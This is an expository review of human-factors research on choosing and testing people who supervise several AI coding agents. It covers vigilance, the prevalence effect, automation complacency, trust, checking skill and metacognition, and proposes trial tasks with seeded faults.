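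A trait can also affect performance through a state, which makes the trait's correlation with performance small. Among students in the simulation, distress correlated −.35 with conscientiousness and .29 with neuroticism. Suppose distress correlated −.25 with accuracy, and conscientiousness helped only by reducing distress. Conscientiousness would then correlate with accuracy at .35 × .25, or about .09. Detecting a correlation that small would take about 1,000 people.

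Temporary states, such as engagement in a task, are clearly distinct from stable traits. Matthews and colleagues tested 204 people on two days, and 96 of them had a common cold on the second. The cold reduced both their engagement and their detection of signals, and the loss of engagement statistically accounted for the effect on detection. People don't catch colds at random, but this is better evidence than a questionnaire alone, because the illness came from outside the task. A capable supervisor may therefore miss more signals while ill.

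Some people's attention lapses more often than others', and this tendency can be a stable trait even though each lapse is temporary. Nash Unsworth and his colleagues distinguish the intensity of attention, or how much of it a person gives to a task at a given moment, from its consistency, or how steadily the person keeps that up. Two developers could have the same average score even if one is always slightly inattentive and the other is usually sharp but sometimes drifts off completely. Brady and colleagues cite work by Unsworth's group suggesting that people with greater working memory stay more alert through long periods with nothing to do. Nobody seems to have tested whether intensity or consistency predicts how well people supervise AI agents.

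Which traits matter also depends on the task. *Predicting Performance, Subjective States And Coping Strategy In A Vigilance Task* describes an experiment in which people monitored one, two or four displays. The importance of cognitive traits depended mostly on whether the task was sensory or involved symbols, while the importance of emotional traits also depended on the number of displays. A trait that helps someone watch one agent may therefore matter more or less when they watch four.

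Coping style looks like a strong exception to the poor record of questionnaires. In the Air Force meta-analysis, monitoring performance correlated .34 with concentrating on solving the problem and −.33 with avoiding it. But the questionnaire's wording matters a lot. *Vigilant Warrior™* (Weldon and Shingledecker, 2009) describes the development study for a military selection test. People completed a 12-minute vigilance test and then said how they had coped with it. Depending on the version of the test, detection correlated .28 or .40 with task-focused coping and −.43 or −.30 with avoidance.

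People who find a test too hard may give up and then truthfully report that they avoided it, in which case their poor performance caused their coping score. Asking applicants how they usually cope with difficulty measures something different, and they can easily give a favourable answer. An employer who wants to use coping scores should ask about coping immediately after a demanding trial, and shouldn't expect .34 from an ordinary application form.

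Boredom proneness has even weaker support, partly because it's unclear whether its correlation in the meta-analysis is positive or negative. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues had nine students each supervise four simulated vehicles during two four-hour sessions. The work required only 2.1% of their time, so boredom proneness should have mattered. But it didn't predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same boredom proneness score.

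With nine students, though, a correlation had to be about .7 or higher to be significant, and most of these students weren't easily bored. Mkrtchyan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the second-best performer was distracted about 45% of the time but kept returning to the task in a regular cycle. Distraction may do little harm if a person reliably returns to the task.

### Why people miss rarer faults more often

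Time on watch is only one reason supervisors miss faults. People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

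Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group later found that, with baggage-like pictures, people still missed more targets when targets were rare, even if they could make corrections. A developer can usually reopen an approved output too, but this only helps if they do it before anyone uses the output.

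An older experiment suggests that the criterion is a large part of the explanation. In 1969, as Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one was slightly larger. A larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. When it was rarer, people reported it less often, whether or not it was there.

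One theory, called probability matching, is that trained people learn to raise about as many flags as there are real targets. If so, employers who have a set of tests or another AI system check the agents' work first may make the supervisor more likely to miss the errors that remain.

Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. A filter removes 90 of the faulty ones and passes all 900 sound ones. The supervisor now reviews 910 outputs containing 10 faults, so the fault rate has dropped from 10% to 1.1%. In general, if p is the original fault rate and f is the share of faults the filter removes, the new rate is:

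p(1 − f) ÷ [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)]

If the supervisor has a d′ of 2 and matches the number of flags to the number of faults, the catch rate falls from about 61% to 33%.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Faults reaching the supervisor | 100 | 10 |
| Faults the supervisor catches | About 61 | About 3 |
| Faults that get through | About 39 | About 7 |

The filter is still worth having, because far fewer faults get through. But seven get through, rather than the roughly four expected if the supervisor still caught 61%. In this example, the filter could increase the total number of missed faults only if it raised the supervisor's miss rate more than tenfold, which is impossible when the rate starts at 39%.

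The remaining faults will probably also be harder to find, because a filter removes the easy ones first. Brady and colleagues expect future automated systems to make fewer but more complex errors, each harder to detect and understand. This complexity is a separate problem from rarity. Asking the supervisor to flag more readily could offset a strict criterion, but it would produce more false alarms and wouldn't help anyone understand a complicated fault.

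Nobody seems to have repeated Wolfe's experiment with AI agents, varying how often they fail while keeping the faults the same. The drop in fixes after a correct result in the Python experiment is suggestive, but that experiment didn't vary the overall fault rate, so the size of the effect on a supervisor is unknown. An employer who uses a filter should add seeded errors after it, at about the rate at which real faults get through, because otherwise the supervisor's score will reflect an easier task than the real one.

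### Which tests to use and how long to run them

Several vigilance tests take little time, but they measure different things.

| Test | What the person does | Best use for an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor Vigilance Task | Reacts as fast as possible when a timer starts | Measuring alertness on a particular day |
| Sustained Attention to Response Task | Presses a key for every digit except one | A rough check on careless responding |
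| ANTI-Vea | Responds to arrows, watches for one that is out of line, and sometimes stops a timer | Comparing detection with simple alertness |
| Short vigilance test | Looks for rare letter pairs in a fast, partly obscured stream | Ranking candidates for monitoring |

The Psychomotor Vigilance Task usually takes ten minutes or less, and scores hardly improve with practice. Klein and Feltmate report that even three-minute versions detect the effects of lost sleep. The task is therefore useful for checking alertness during a shift but risky for hiring, because a good candidate who slept badly could fail. Some researchers doubt that the Sustained Attention to Response Task measures vigilance at all, because its digits are so easy to tell apart. Its errors also partly reflect a tendency to press the key too readily.

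The ANTI-Vea, which people can take at home, separately measures two abilities that matter in different parts of a supervisor's job. Stopping a timer requires only a quick reaction, like noticing that an agent has halted. Spotting a misplaced arrow requires judging each display and sometimes giving an unusual response, which is slightly more like checking output. However, the test doesn't require people to work out what could be wrong with a program.

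The short vigilance test has the best evidence as a selection tool. Weldon and Shingledecker included a 12-minute version in a 45-minute battery that also tested reasoning and vocabulary and asked about stress. They then gave 462 people an hour-long task in which military vehicles moved across a map. Every second, the two gun barrels of one tank appeared for a twentieth of a second, and people had to report when the lengths were wrong.

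In the version where people compared the two barrels, the reasoning and vocabulary tests explained 8.6% of the variance in performance. The short test added 19.8 percentage points and engagement another 4.3, for a total of about 33%. In the versions where people had to remember the normal length, the ability tests explained 15.0% and the short test added 12.0 points. Personality was unrelated to performance.

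*Predicting battlefield vigilance*, by Matthews, Warm and colleagues (2014), reports 24% to 44% across the four versions of the task, compared with typically less than 10% for standard tests. It appears to describe the same 462 people, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The developers also ran the study themselves, and watching gun barrels flash on a map has little in common with reading an agent's work.

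Within that hour, the ranking of candidates was quite stable. The hour-long score had a reliability of .97 across six ten-minute periods, which implies an average correlation of about .84 between periods. An employer hiring people to watch such a display for an hour could learn a lot from the first ten minutes.

A short test may not predict how well someone pays attention in the second hour. In the drone simulation, the worst results came between 75 and 105 minutes, long after a 12-minute test would end. Short tests also make signals fast and hard to see so that performance declines quickly, which puts people under heavy load. Someone who copes well with that load might still lose focus while three agents run without needing help. Motivation also affects the results, because almost anyone can concentrate for ten minutes when a job depends on it.

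A candidate's performance in the second hour, regardless of the first, is a better measure than the drop from an early score to a late one, which is another unreliable difference score. In the development study, scores from different two-minute periods of the short test correlated at about .69. If each of those scores had a reliability of .80, the difference between two of them would have a reliability of only about .35. Hemmerich and colleagues add that individuals rarely follow the smooth curve seen in group averages.

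An employer can give all candidates a short vigilance test and a reasoning test, then give those on the shortlist a two-hour trial with recorded agent sessions. The trial should include agents that stall or ask questions, so that the employer can see whether response times lengthen. One such event every two or three minutes would give 20 to 30 in the second hour. Candidates shouldn't know exactly when the session will end, because a final effort could hide a decline in attention.

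A trial of this length is too short to also measure how people deal with very rare faults. At a fault rate of 1.1%, a candidate would have to review more than 2,000 outputs to see 24 faulty ones, which is about the minimum for a rough comparison. Planting errors in real work over a period of months is a better way to measure this.

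## Testing readiness to doubt the machine

A supervisor can stay alert for two hours and still approve billing tests that ignore refunds, because the agent has been right all morning and two other sessions are waiting. A questionnaire about trust in technology probably won't screen out such people, because how much people check depends heavily on what else they have to do, and what they say about trust can be a poor guide to how they use automation. Some traits seem to change how people respond to a faulty aid, but a trait that helps with one kind of fault may hurt with another.

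### Over-reliance as a choice about where to look

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two problems that researchers had mostly studied separately. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little. Automation bias means following a decision aid's bad advice, or failing to act because the aid gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both by where people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks has to neglect something, and a source that is usually right is the easiest to neglect. Neglecting it usually causes no problems, so the person has little reason to stop.

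Parasuraman had shown this with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993. People kept a cursor on a target and managed fuel while supervising an automated engine monitor that sometimes failed. They caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the engine monitor caught nearly all of them. Complacency therefore seems to arise only when people have both competing work and a dependable machine, as someone supervising three agents does.

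Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and bias among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, for example, air traffic controllers were worse at spotting a conflict when an imperfect aid failed to warn them than when they worked without the aid. A candidate who has used coding agents every day for two years may know more about their typical faults, but an employer can't assume that this person checks the agents' work more.

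Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent, however. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even an ideal monitor would look at a reliable source only occasionally, and would therefore miss some of its failures. To call someone complacent, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than they should have. For a supervisor of AI agents, a check is worth making when:

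p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is faulty, q is the chance that the check would reveal the fault, L is the minutes of work lost if a fault is missed, and c is the minutes the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and reveals 60% of faults. If the agent is wrong 30% of the time, the check is worthwhile when a missed fault would lose more than about 56 minutes of work. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, that threshold rises to about five and a half hours.

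Checking one agent's work can delay more of the other work when the workload is heavier. If two other agents sit idle during a ten-minute check, more than ten minutes of work is lost, so checking less under a heavy workload is partly sensible. People are over-relying on the agents when they skip checks that would still be worth the delay. Checking the billing code would usually be worth it, because one wrong rule about refunds could affect thousands of bills.

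### Equal attention to unequal machines

By this formula, a supervisor should usually spend more effort on an agent that fails more often. People may not do so by default. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their gaze almost equally among the displays throughout the experiment. They also detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability, though less well under high workload.

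Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that people form one level of trust for the whole set of machines instead of a separate level for each. This may be compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which mainly concerns manual work drawing attention away from automated work. Busy people could neglect all the automated displays equally, although the account might seem to suggest that they would look least at the most reliable one.

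The kind of failure mattered more than the reliability of the display. People overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a miss, unlike a false alarm, gives them nothing to inspect and reject. The refund error resembles a miss, because the agent reports that every test has passed. An agent that stops to ask an unnecessary question is more like a false alarm, and is much harder to overlook.

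System-wide trust may make more sense with AI agents than with the three displays. A developer's three sessions often use the same model, so the difference in risk comes more from the tickets than from the agents. An agent that reliably corrects spelling in a help page may be much less reliable when it changes how a program stores payments. Supervisors should therefore adjust how much they check to the task. The results from Foroughi and colleagues are averages, and some people may have adjusted their checking much better than others, but nobody seems to have established which trait those people share.

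### How people respond to false alarms and silence

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system raises an alert. Reliance, in this narrower sense, means taking no precautions when it is silent. Over-reliance on AI agents can involve either. A developer complies when they accept an agent's warning that a file is broken, and relies when they assume that an agent has understood the ticket because it asked no questions.

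In theory, frequent false alarms should make people comply less, and frequent misses should make them rely less. But *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reviews mixed evidence. In some earlier drone simulations, false alarms and misses had fairly separate effects. In others, false alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, apparently because they reduced people's trust in the whole system.

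Chen and Terrence suspected that differences between people might explain the conflict. In their experiment, 24 students did the jobs of a tank gunner and a robot operator at once. They searched for hostile targets around their own vehicle, looked for other targets through a robot's camera, and answered spoken questions about directions and radio call signs. An aid showed the direction of hostile targets near the vehicle with an icon on the screen and vibrating devices around the waist. For half the students the aid raised false alarms, and for the other half it missed targets.

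| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile targets signalled | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Alerts that were right | 56% | 100% |
| Silences that were right | 100% | 56% |

Both aids were 60% reliable overall, but the best response to each differed. With the false-alarm-prone aid, a gunner could find every hostile target by following up every alert. Gunners with the miss-prone aid had to keep searching on their own, because waiting for alerts would find only two of the ten hostile targets.

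Students who rated their attention control low did better with the false-alarm-prone aid, and those who rated it high did better with the miss-prone aid. Chen and Terrence infer that the low group followed the alerts from either aid, which worked well when the aid signalled every target and badly when it signalled only two. The high group searched for themselves, which helped when the miss-prone aid gave no alert, but they seem to have ignored alerts from the false-alarm-prone aid that would have led them to real targets. The same pattern appeared in the robot task, which the aid did not help with.

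Doubting the machine therefore isn't always an advantage. A supervisor who has dismissed an agent's last five warnings as fussy may also dismiss the sixth, which is real. Searching without a prompt is more useful for catching hidden faults such as the refund error, so the high group looks better there. The low group's habit would be safer with an agent that asks many needless questions but always speaks up before doing damage.

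This is weak evidence for choosing between candidates. With 12 students per aid, an even split would leave about six in each combination of aid and attention score. Chen and Terrence also report that the pattern for civilians, whom students had to spot without help from the aid, was significant at the 5% level, but their test statistic, F(1, 16) = 3.602, corresponds to a p-value of about .08. The results for hostile targets (p ≈ .015) and the robot task (p ≈ .04) meet the threshold. Attention scores came from a 21-item questionnaire, so the results provide little evidence about timed tests of attention control such as the Squared tests.

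Both aids were also unusually unreliable. Chen and Terrence cite an earlier meta-analysis in which an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Ignoring alerts from a 60% reliable system is more reasonable than ignoring an agent that is right 90% of the time, so the high group might behave quite differently with a more reliable aid.

Among students with the miss-prone aid, those with low attention control seemed to depend on it more as the robot task became harder, while those with high attention control depended on it about as much as before. The attention account of over-reliance predicts this pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

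### Supervising robots through another agent

Later experiments by Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and their colleagues more closely resemble supervising agents that manage other agents. They used RoboLeader, a software agent that coordinates a team of robots so that a person doesn't have to instruct each one. In the experiment described in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010), people supervised four or eight robots. Their spatial ability was related to how many targets they found, and their self-rated attention control was related to how heavy the workload felt.

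*Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011) describes a second experiment, in which RoboLeader made mistakes. Its recommendations were either 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The kind of error affected how well people found targets, edited the robots' routes and kept track of the situation. People with greater spatial ability were better at finding targets and editing routes, the two tasks that required the most visual scanning.

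According to an Army report on the same experiment, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, self-rated attention control affected communication and gauge monitoring more than the main tasks. Its benefit therefore appeared mostly in tasks that people are likely to drop when they are busy. For someone supervising AI agents, answering a waiting session while reviewing another one's code may be a similar side task. Handling such tasks well is useful, but it is a different skill from recognising that RoboLeader has recommended a bad route.

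Chen (2011), in *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment*, reaches a similar conclusion from three experiments in which people did the gunner and robot operator jobs together. Spatial ability consistently predicted how well people found targets, while attention control affected how they dealt with unreliable aids. The spatial ability result is the best-supported finding in these experiments, but it is probably the least relevant to supervising agents that write code.

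More automation didn't help everyone equally. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 30 people led a convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for armed civilians and vehicles. They did everything themselves, let an agent called RoboLeader keep the vehicles properly spaced, or let it both space the vehicles and propose new routes for them to approve. People with low spatial ability did better with each increase in RoboLeader's help, but those with high spatial ability did worse when it had the most autonomy, perhaps because they became less involved.

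People who rated their attention control highly benefited from more automation, while those who rated it low didn't. This may be because automation frees attention that only people with good attention control put to use. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) reports that people with lower attention control preferred higher levels of automation while detecting visual and auditory targets. Together, these results suggest that the people who want to hand over the most work aren't necessarily those who gain the most from doing so.

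Wright and colleagues tested many relationships with few people, though. They measured four traits (two spatial tests, an attention questionnaire and a measure of gaming) and four outcomes (targets found, false alarms, awareness of the situation and workload), which makes 16 possible interactions with the level of automation. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 56% chance of at least one significant result.

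*Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues, 2013), which appears to describe the same 30 people, reports that frequent players of action games had better awareness of the situation. Only 13 people counted as frequent players, meaning they played at least weekly and mostly chose fast games that tested physical skill. Familiarity with game-like displays could again explain the advantage.

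### Multitasking ability and imperfect automation

Most of these experiments measured whatever traits seemed relevant and looked for interactions with the automation. A group at the University of Western Australia instead reasoned that automation designed to reduce multitasking should change how much multitasking ability matters, so they measured that ability and provided automation to support it.

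In *One size fits one*, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues gave people cognitive tests that yielded a single multitasking score. The participants then did a simulated air traffic control job with or without automation. They had to accept aircraft entering their airspace, hand off aircraft that were leaving, and detect conflicts between flights. Occasional questions tested their situation awareness, such as which other aircraft was at the same altitude as a particular flight.

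Multitasking ability changed how automation affected acceptances and handoffs, but not how it affected conflict detection or situation awareness, neither of which improved with automation. People's multitasking scores did predict how well they detected conflicts and kept track of the traffic, with or without automation.

Conflict detection is again the part most like catching an agent's hidden error. If the result carries over, multitasking ability will still matter for finding problems even when supervisors have better tools for starting agents and moving work between them. Those tools could still narrow or widen the gap between supervisors in how much routine work they finish, so an employer who measured only finished tickets might misjudge whether the trait still mattered.

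Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis, *Less is More* (2023), extends the approach by examining whether an employer could use someone's multitasking profile to predict their performance with a particular kind of automation. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) examines whether multitasking ability changes both the benefit and the burden of supervising automation that fails. For hiring, the important comparison is how many of the automation's failures good and poor multitaskers catch. A difference in performance while the automation works correctly would be weak evidence of over-reliance.

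### What trust questionnaires miss

Psychologists distinguish a general willingness to trust machines, which is a trait, from trust in a particular system after using it, which can change within minutes. One might expect people high in either to use automation more and check it less. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours, to test whether such people do use automation more.

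The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable, and a prompt sometimes suggested doing so when their performance fell. At the start, they filled in a six-item questionnaire about their general trust in automation, and after each of four five-minute trials they filled in a 12-item questionnaire about this system.

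Aviators' general trust predicted their trust in the system (p = .047), but neither questionnaire score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they followed the prompts. Their use of automation depended much more on the task. They chose to automate resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt a heavier workload. They used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable, although each trial was short and they may not have noticed the difference.

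With 17 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about .63 or higher, so trust could have a moderate effect that Ranes and colleagues had little chance of finding. They also measured reliance by how long the automation was on, and someone can leave automation running while watching it closely. The aviators may have done that, because their workload ratings didn't fall when they used the automation more. The study is therefore evidence that stated trust can fail to predict use, but only indirect evidence about catching errors.

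Chen and Terrence found a similar gap. Students with high and low attention control responded very differently to the faulty aids, but their reported trust in them didn't differ significantly. Both studies are small, but neither gives an employer a reason to prefer candidates who say AI is generally untrustworthy over those who say it is trustworthy.

More specific beliefs about automation may be more informative. Some people expect it to work almost perfectly, and some think a machine that makes one mistake is useless. In 2015, Stephanie Merritt and colleagues developed a questionnaire for this "perfect automation schema" and found that the two beliefs were only weakly related. Only the second, all-or-nothing belief was associated with a greater loss of trust after an aid made errors.

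An all-or-nothing thinker may approve an agent's work too easily until the first visible error, then redo everything by hand, including the sound work. But the questionnaire predicted changes in trust, and trust may not predict behaviour. A better test would include an obvious error halfway through and measure whether candidates start checking more carefully or just reject more outputs.

Under the formula for checking, conscientiousness may help with monitoring but hurt when the workload is heavy, because careful people keep making low-value checks even though they need the time for other work. A conscientious developer might spend an hour confirming that a button is the right shade of blue. Employers need to know which checks a candidate drops when time is short.

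Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, is a common measure in research on AI advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked participants to choose ingredient substitutions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to take an extra step before they could use the advice, such as making their own choice first. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation, and on average people with a higher need for cognition benefited more.

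Need for cognition looks like a promising predictor of who will catch hidden errors, because thinking of an untested refund takes effort that nobody requires. But it may add little to a reasoning test, since people who enjoy thinking also tend to reason somewhat better. The experiment involved single decisions with no other agents waiting, and someone who enjoys thinking hard could spend too long on the most interesting problem. Candidates can also easily guess that employers want them to say they like complicated problems. Until researchers test it on people supervising several agents, need for cognition is better suited to a pilot study than to hiring decisions.

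### A test in which agents deserve different amounts of doubt

An employer can directly observe how readily candidates doubt the agents by giving them more work than they can check. Suppose three recorded agents each submit 20 outputs, of which one, three and six are faulty (5%, 15% and 30%). The candidate has time to check 30 outputs thoroughly, and each check of a faulty output has a 60% chance of finding the fault.

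| Checks on the best, middle and worst agents | Faults found on average |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 3.0 |
| 4, 8, 18 | 4.1 |
| 0, 10, 20 | 4.5 |

Dividing checks equally, as people divided their gaze in the three-display experiment, finds a third fewer faults than concentrating on the two worst agents. Ignoring the best agent gives the highest score in this example but would be unwise at work, because that agent's reliability could change. The second strategy is nearly as good and would catch that change sooner. The faults in this example are equally serious, but if the best agent handled payments and the worst edited help pages, a good supervisor should check more of the payments.

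Some candidates may check every agent equally often because they haven't noticed which one fails more, and others because they don't act on what they know. To tell these apart, the employer can run one session in which candidates have to learn the fault rates from experience and another in which the instructions state them. Training could probably help candidates who do well only when told the rates. Those who still divide their checks equally may have a more serious problem or may have misunderstood the instructions, so it is worth asking them why.

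The test should also include an automated checker that sometimes flags a sound output and sometimes passes a faulty one. Reporting a candidate's results separately for each kind of mistake would show whether they follow every flag, ignore them all, or investigate. A single accuracy score would hide the differences that Chen and Terrence saw, because each group of students did well with one aid and poorly with the other.

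Recording what candidates open before they approve something also helps, because it gives the employer evidence from every output instead of only the faulty ones. In a 2008 study of a simulated process control job, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey compared the information people looked at with what they needed to verify an aid's diagnosis. For the billing function, the necessary information might be the rule about refunds, the list of test cases and the result of one refund. A candidate who approves the work without opening the first two has relied on the agent, even if the output is sound.

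Ten faults are too few to rank people. The candidate's choices of what to check give 60 observations in the same session, so they may produce a reliable score sooner, though a pilot would have to confirm this. The employer should also plant some faults after long runs of sound work and others just after an obvious failure. Otherwise, a candidate who becomes doubtful for only a few minutes after each failure could look consistently careful.

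Candidates need a realistic workload throughout, since people in the 1993 experiment had little trouble when the engine monitor was their only task. How well each person checks three agents is a better measure than the drop from one agent to three, which would be another unreliable difference score. The test should leave out needless approval requests, because they can tire anyone into clicking "yes" and the score would then partly reflect poor interface design. It should also give no hint that it is about trust, because almost anyone can act suspicious for an hour.

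## Checking skill in the work being supervised

A supervisor who doubts the billing tests still has to work out what is wrong with them. The evidence supports requiring supervisors to be able to judge the work well on their own. An employer could go further and require them to be able to do the agents' work themselves, but that would rule out anyone whose agents write programs beyond their own ability. The ability to judge the work may also fade once agents do most of it.

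### Spotting conflicts by hand

In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Natalie Griffiths and colleagues (2024) tested whether skill at a task predicts how well people supervise a machine doing it. Participants judged whether pairs of aircraft on crossing paths would get too close. They then supervised automation that partly or fully detected and resolved such conflicts in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed, people with better manual skill stepped in faster and more accurately.

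Manual skill left much of the variance in intervention unexplained. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that other cognitive skills may explain some of it. Noisy measurement may explain more, as a related experiment from the same laboratory shows. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students directed air traffic for three half-hour sessions. These may be the same students as in the manual skill study, since they had also judged 560 aircraft pairs by hand. The automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, so each student faced only six failures.

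If people's true catch rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a score based on six failures would have a reliability of about .37. Even a perfect measure of the underlying ability would then explain only about 37% of the score's variance. Response times add some information, so the real limit is probably higher.

Performance also varies with a person's temporary state, which a skill test can't capture. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust in the automation was above their own average. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, however, rising trust made people slower.

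### Experts and novices

*The Effect of Flight Expertise and Automation Reliability on Task Performance* (2026) compares people with and without flight expertise on simulated cockpit tasks. Both groups supervised an automated monitoring task while tracking a target and managing resources by hand. The experts did better on the automated task at every level of reliability, without doing worse on the manual tasks. When the automation was highly reliable, the experts may have kept up their performance by working harder mentally.

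Experts differ from novices in more than their knowledge of flying, so the comparison doesn't prove that flight training would make a novice a better monitor. Experts also over-rely on AI. Mitchell and colleagues say this happens especially when experts work slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language. A developer with three tickets could be an expert on one and close to a novice on another.

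### Does programming skill help people catch AI errors?

Two studies from 2026 had different results for programming skill. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers fixed more hidden faults, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and Murali studied 86 programmers and found no evidence that general experience, Python skill, practice at writing checks or use of language models predicted how accurately the programmers judged AI-written checks.

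The range of ability may explain part of the disagreement. Most of Kaufman and Murali's participants had at least moderate Python skill, while the Python experiment included six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The beginners' success rate was equivalent to fixing 2 of 12 hidden faults and the advanced programmers' to fixing 8 of 14, which is a large gap but based on very few faults.

The tasks also differed. Kaufman and Murali's participants compared a short, dense logical statement with a function, which many programmers rarely do. Ten people later talked through the same kind of problem. Nine of them had more than five years of programming experience, but only one had much experience with such statements. General programming experience may not help much with an unfamiliar kind of checking.

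One function returned the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is a single 1, but the faulty check compares that answer with two 1s and rejects it. Only 10% of the people shown this check recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those shown a correct check for the same function recognised that it was right. To find the fault, a person has to think of trying a list with a repeated number, much as a developer has to think of trying a refund.

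An employer should therefore test candidates on the kind of output they will review, and give less weight to years of experience or familiarity with AI tools. For the billing function, knowledge of billing may matter as much as knowledge of Python. Someone who understands refunds but can't write the function could still try a refund, see that the balance is wrong, and send the work back. In the Python experiment, 26 of the 28 successful repairs followed a check of a risk that came from the task's requirements.

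Knowing the requirements isn't always enough. One participant understood the expected output but not all of the code, and accepted the program after running the supplied tests. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argues that if a computer makes decisions better and faster than a person, the person can't check every decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A supervisor in this position needs an independent check, such as known totals for a set of old bills or a colleague who can read the code.

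### Knowing when one's own judgement is weak

Supervisors will sometimes review work they only half understand, and recognising when this happens should help them. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own thinking metacognition. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* separates people's assessment of an AI system from their assessment of their own abilities. A developer could rightly distrust the billing agent and still wrongly believe that they understand refunds well enough to check its work.

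Suppose two developers each judge 100 outputs and get 30 wrong, and a colleague has time to recheck each developer's 20 least confident judgements. If the first developer's confidence is unrelated to accuracy, those 20 will contain about six mistakes. If the second developer is usually less confident when wrong, the second set might contain 15. The two developers are equally accurate alone, but the second is much more useful in a team. Someone who is too confident about everything can still be useful in this way, as long as they are less confident in their mistakes than in their correct judgements.

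In the Python experiment, people were barely more confident when they fixed a hidden fault than when they didn't. Their confidence averaged 4.30 and 4.12 out of 5 in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Seeing their first-round results didn't significantly improve how well their confidence matched their performance, and less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. Explanations can make the problem worse. When Kaufman and Murali added comments that left out part of what a check required, average confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25, but people were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without comments.

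*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports slightly more encouraging results. It uses meta-d′, the d′ at which someone with perfect insight would show the same match between confidence and accuracy. Meta-d′ averaged 0.13 for people guided by AI and 0.09 for those guided by humans, where zero means no insight. Both averages are very low, since an ordinary d′ of 0.13 would let someone pick the faulty one of two outputs about 54% of the time.

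Some evidence suggests that better metacognition improves decisions. In two experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people judged moving dots and then made a final decision after receiving advice. Those with better metacognitive skills combined the advice with their own judgement more effectively. But judging dots is very different from reviewing a program, where people may not realise they have left something out. An employer could reasonably ask candidates for a confidence rating after each review, but shouldn't reject anyone because of these ratings until a pilot shows they predict missed faults.

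### Leading a team of AI agents

Supervising AI agents may seem more like managing people than like programming. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead humans well also lead AI agents well. Each of 249 leaders worked with six teams of three people and six teams of three agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The teams solved puzzles, such as why a machine had broken down. Each member held some clues that nobody else had. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the information and divide 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each was.

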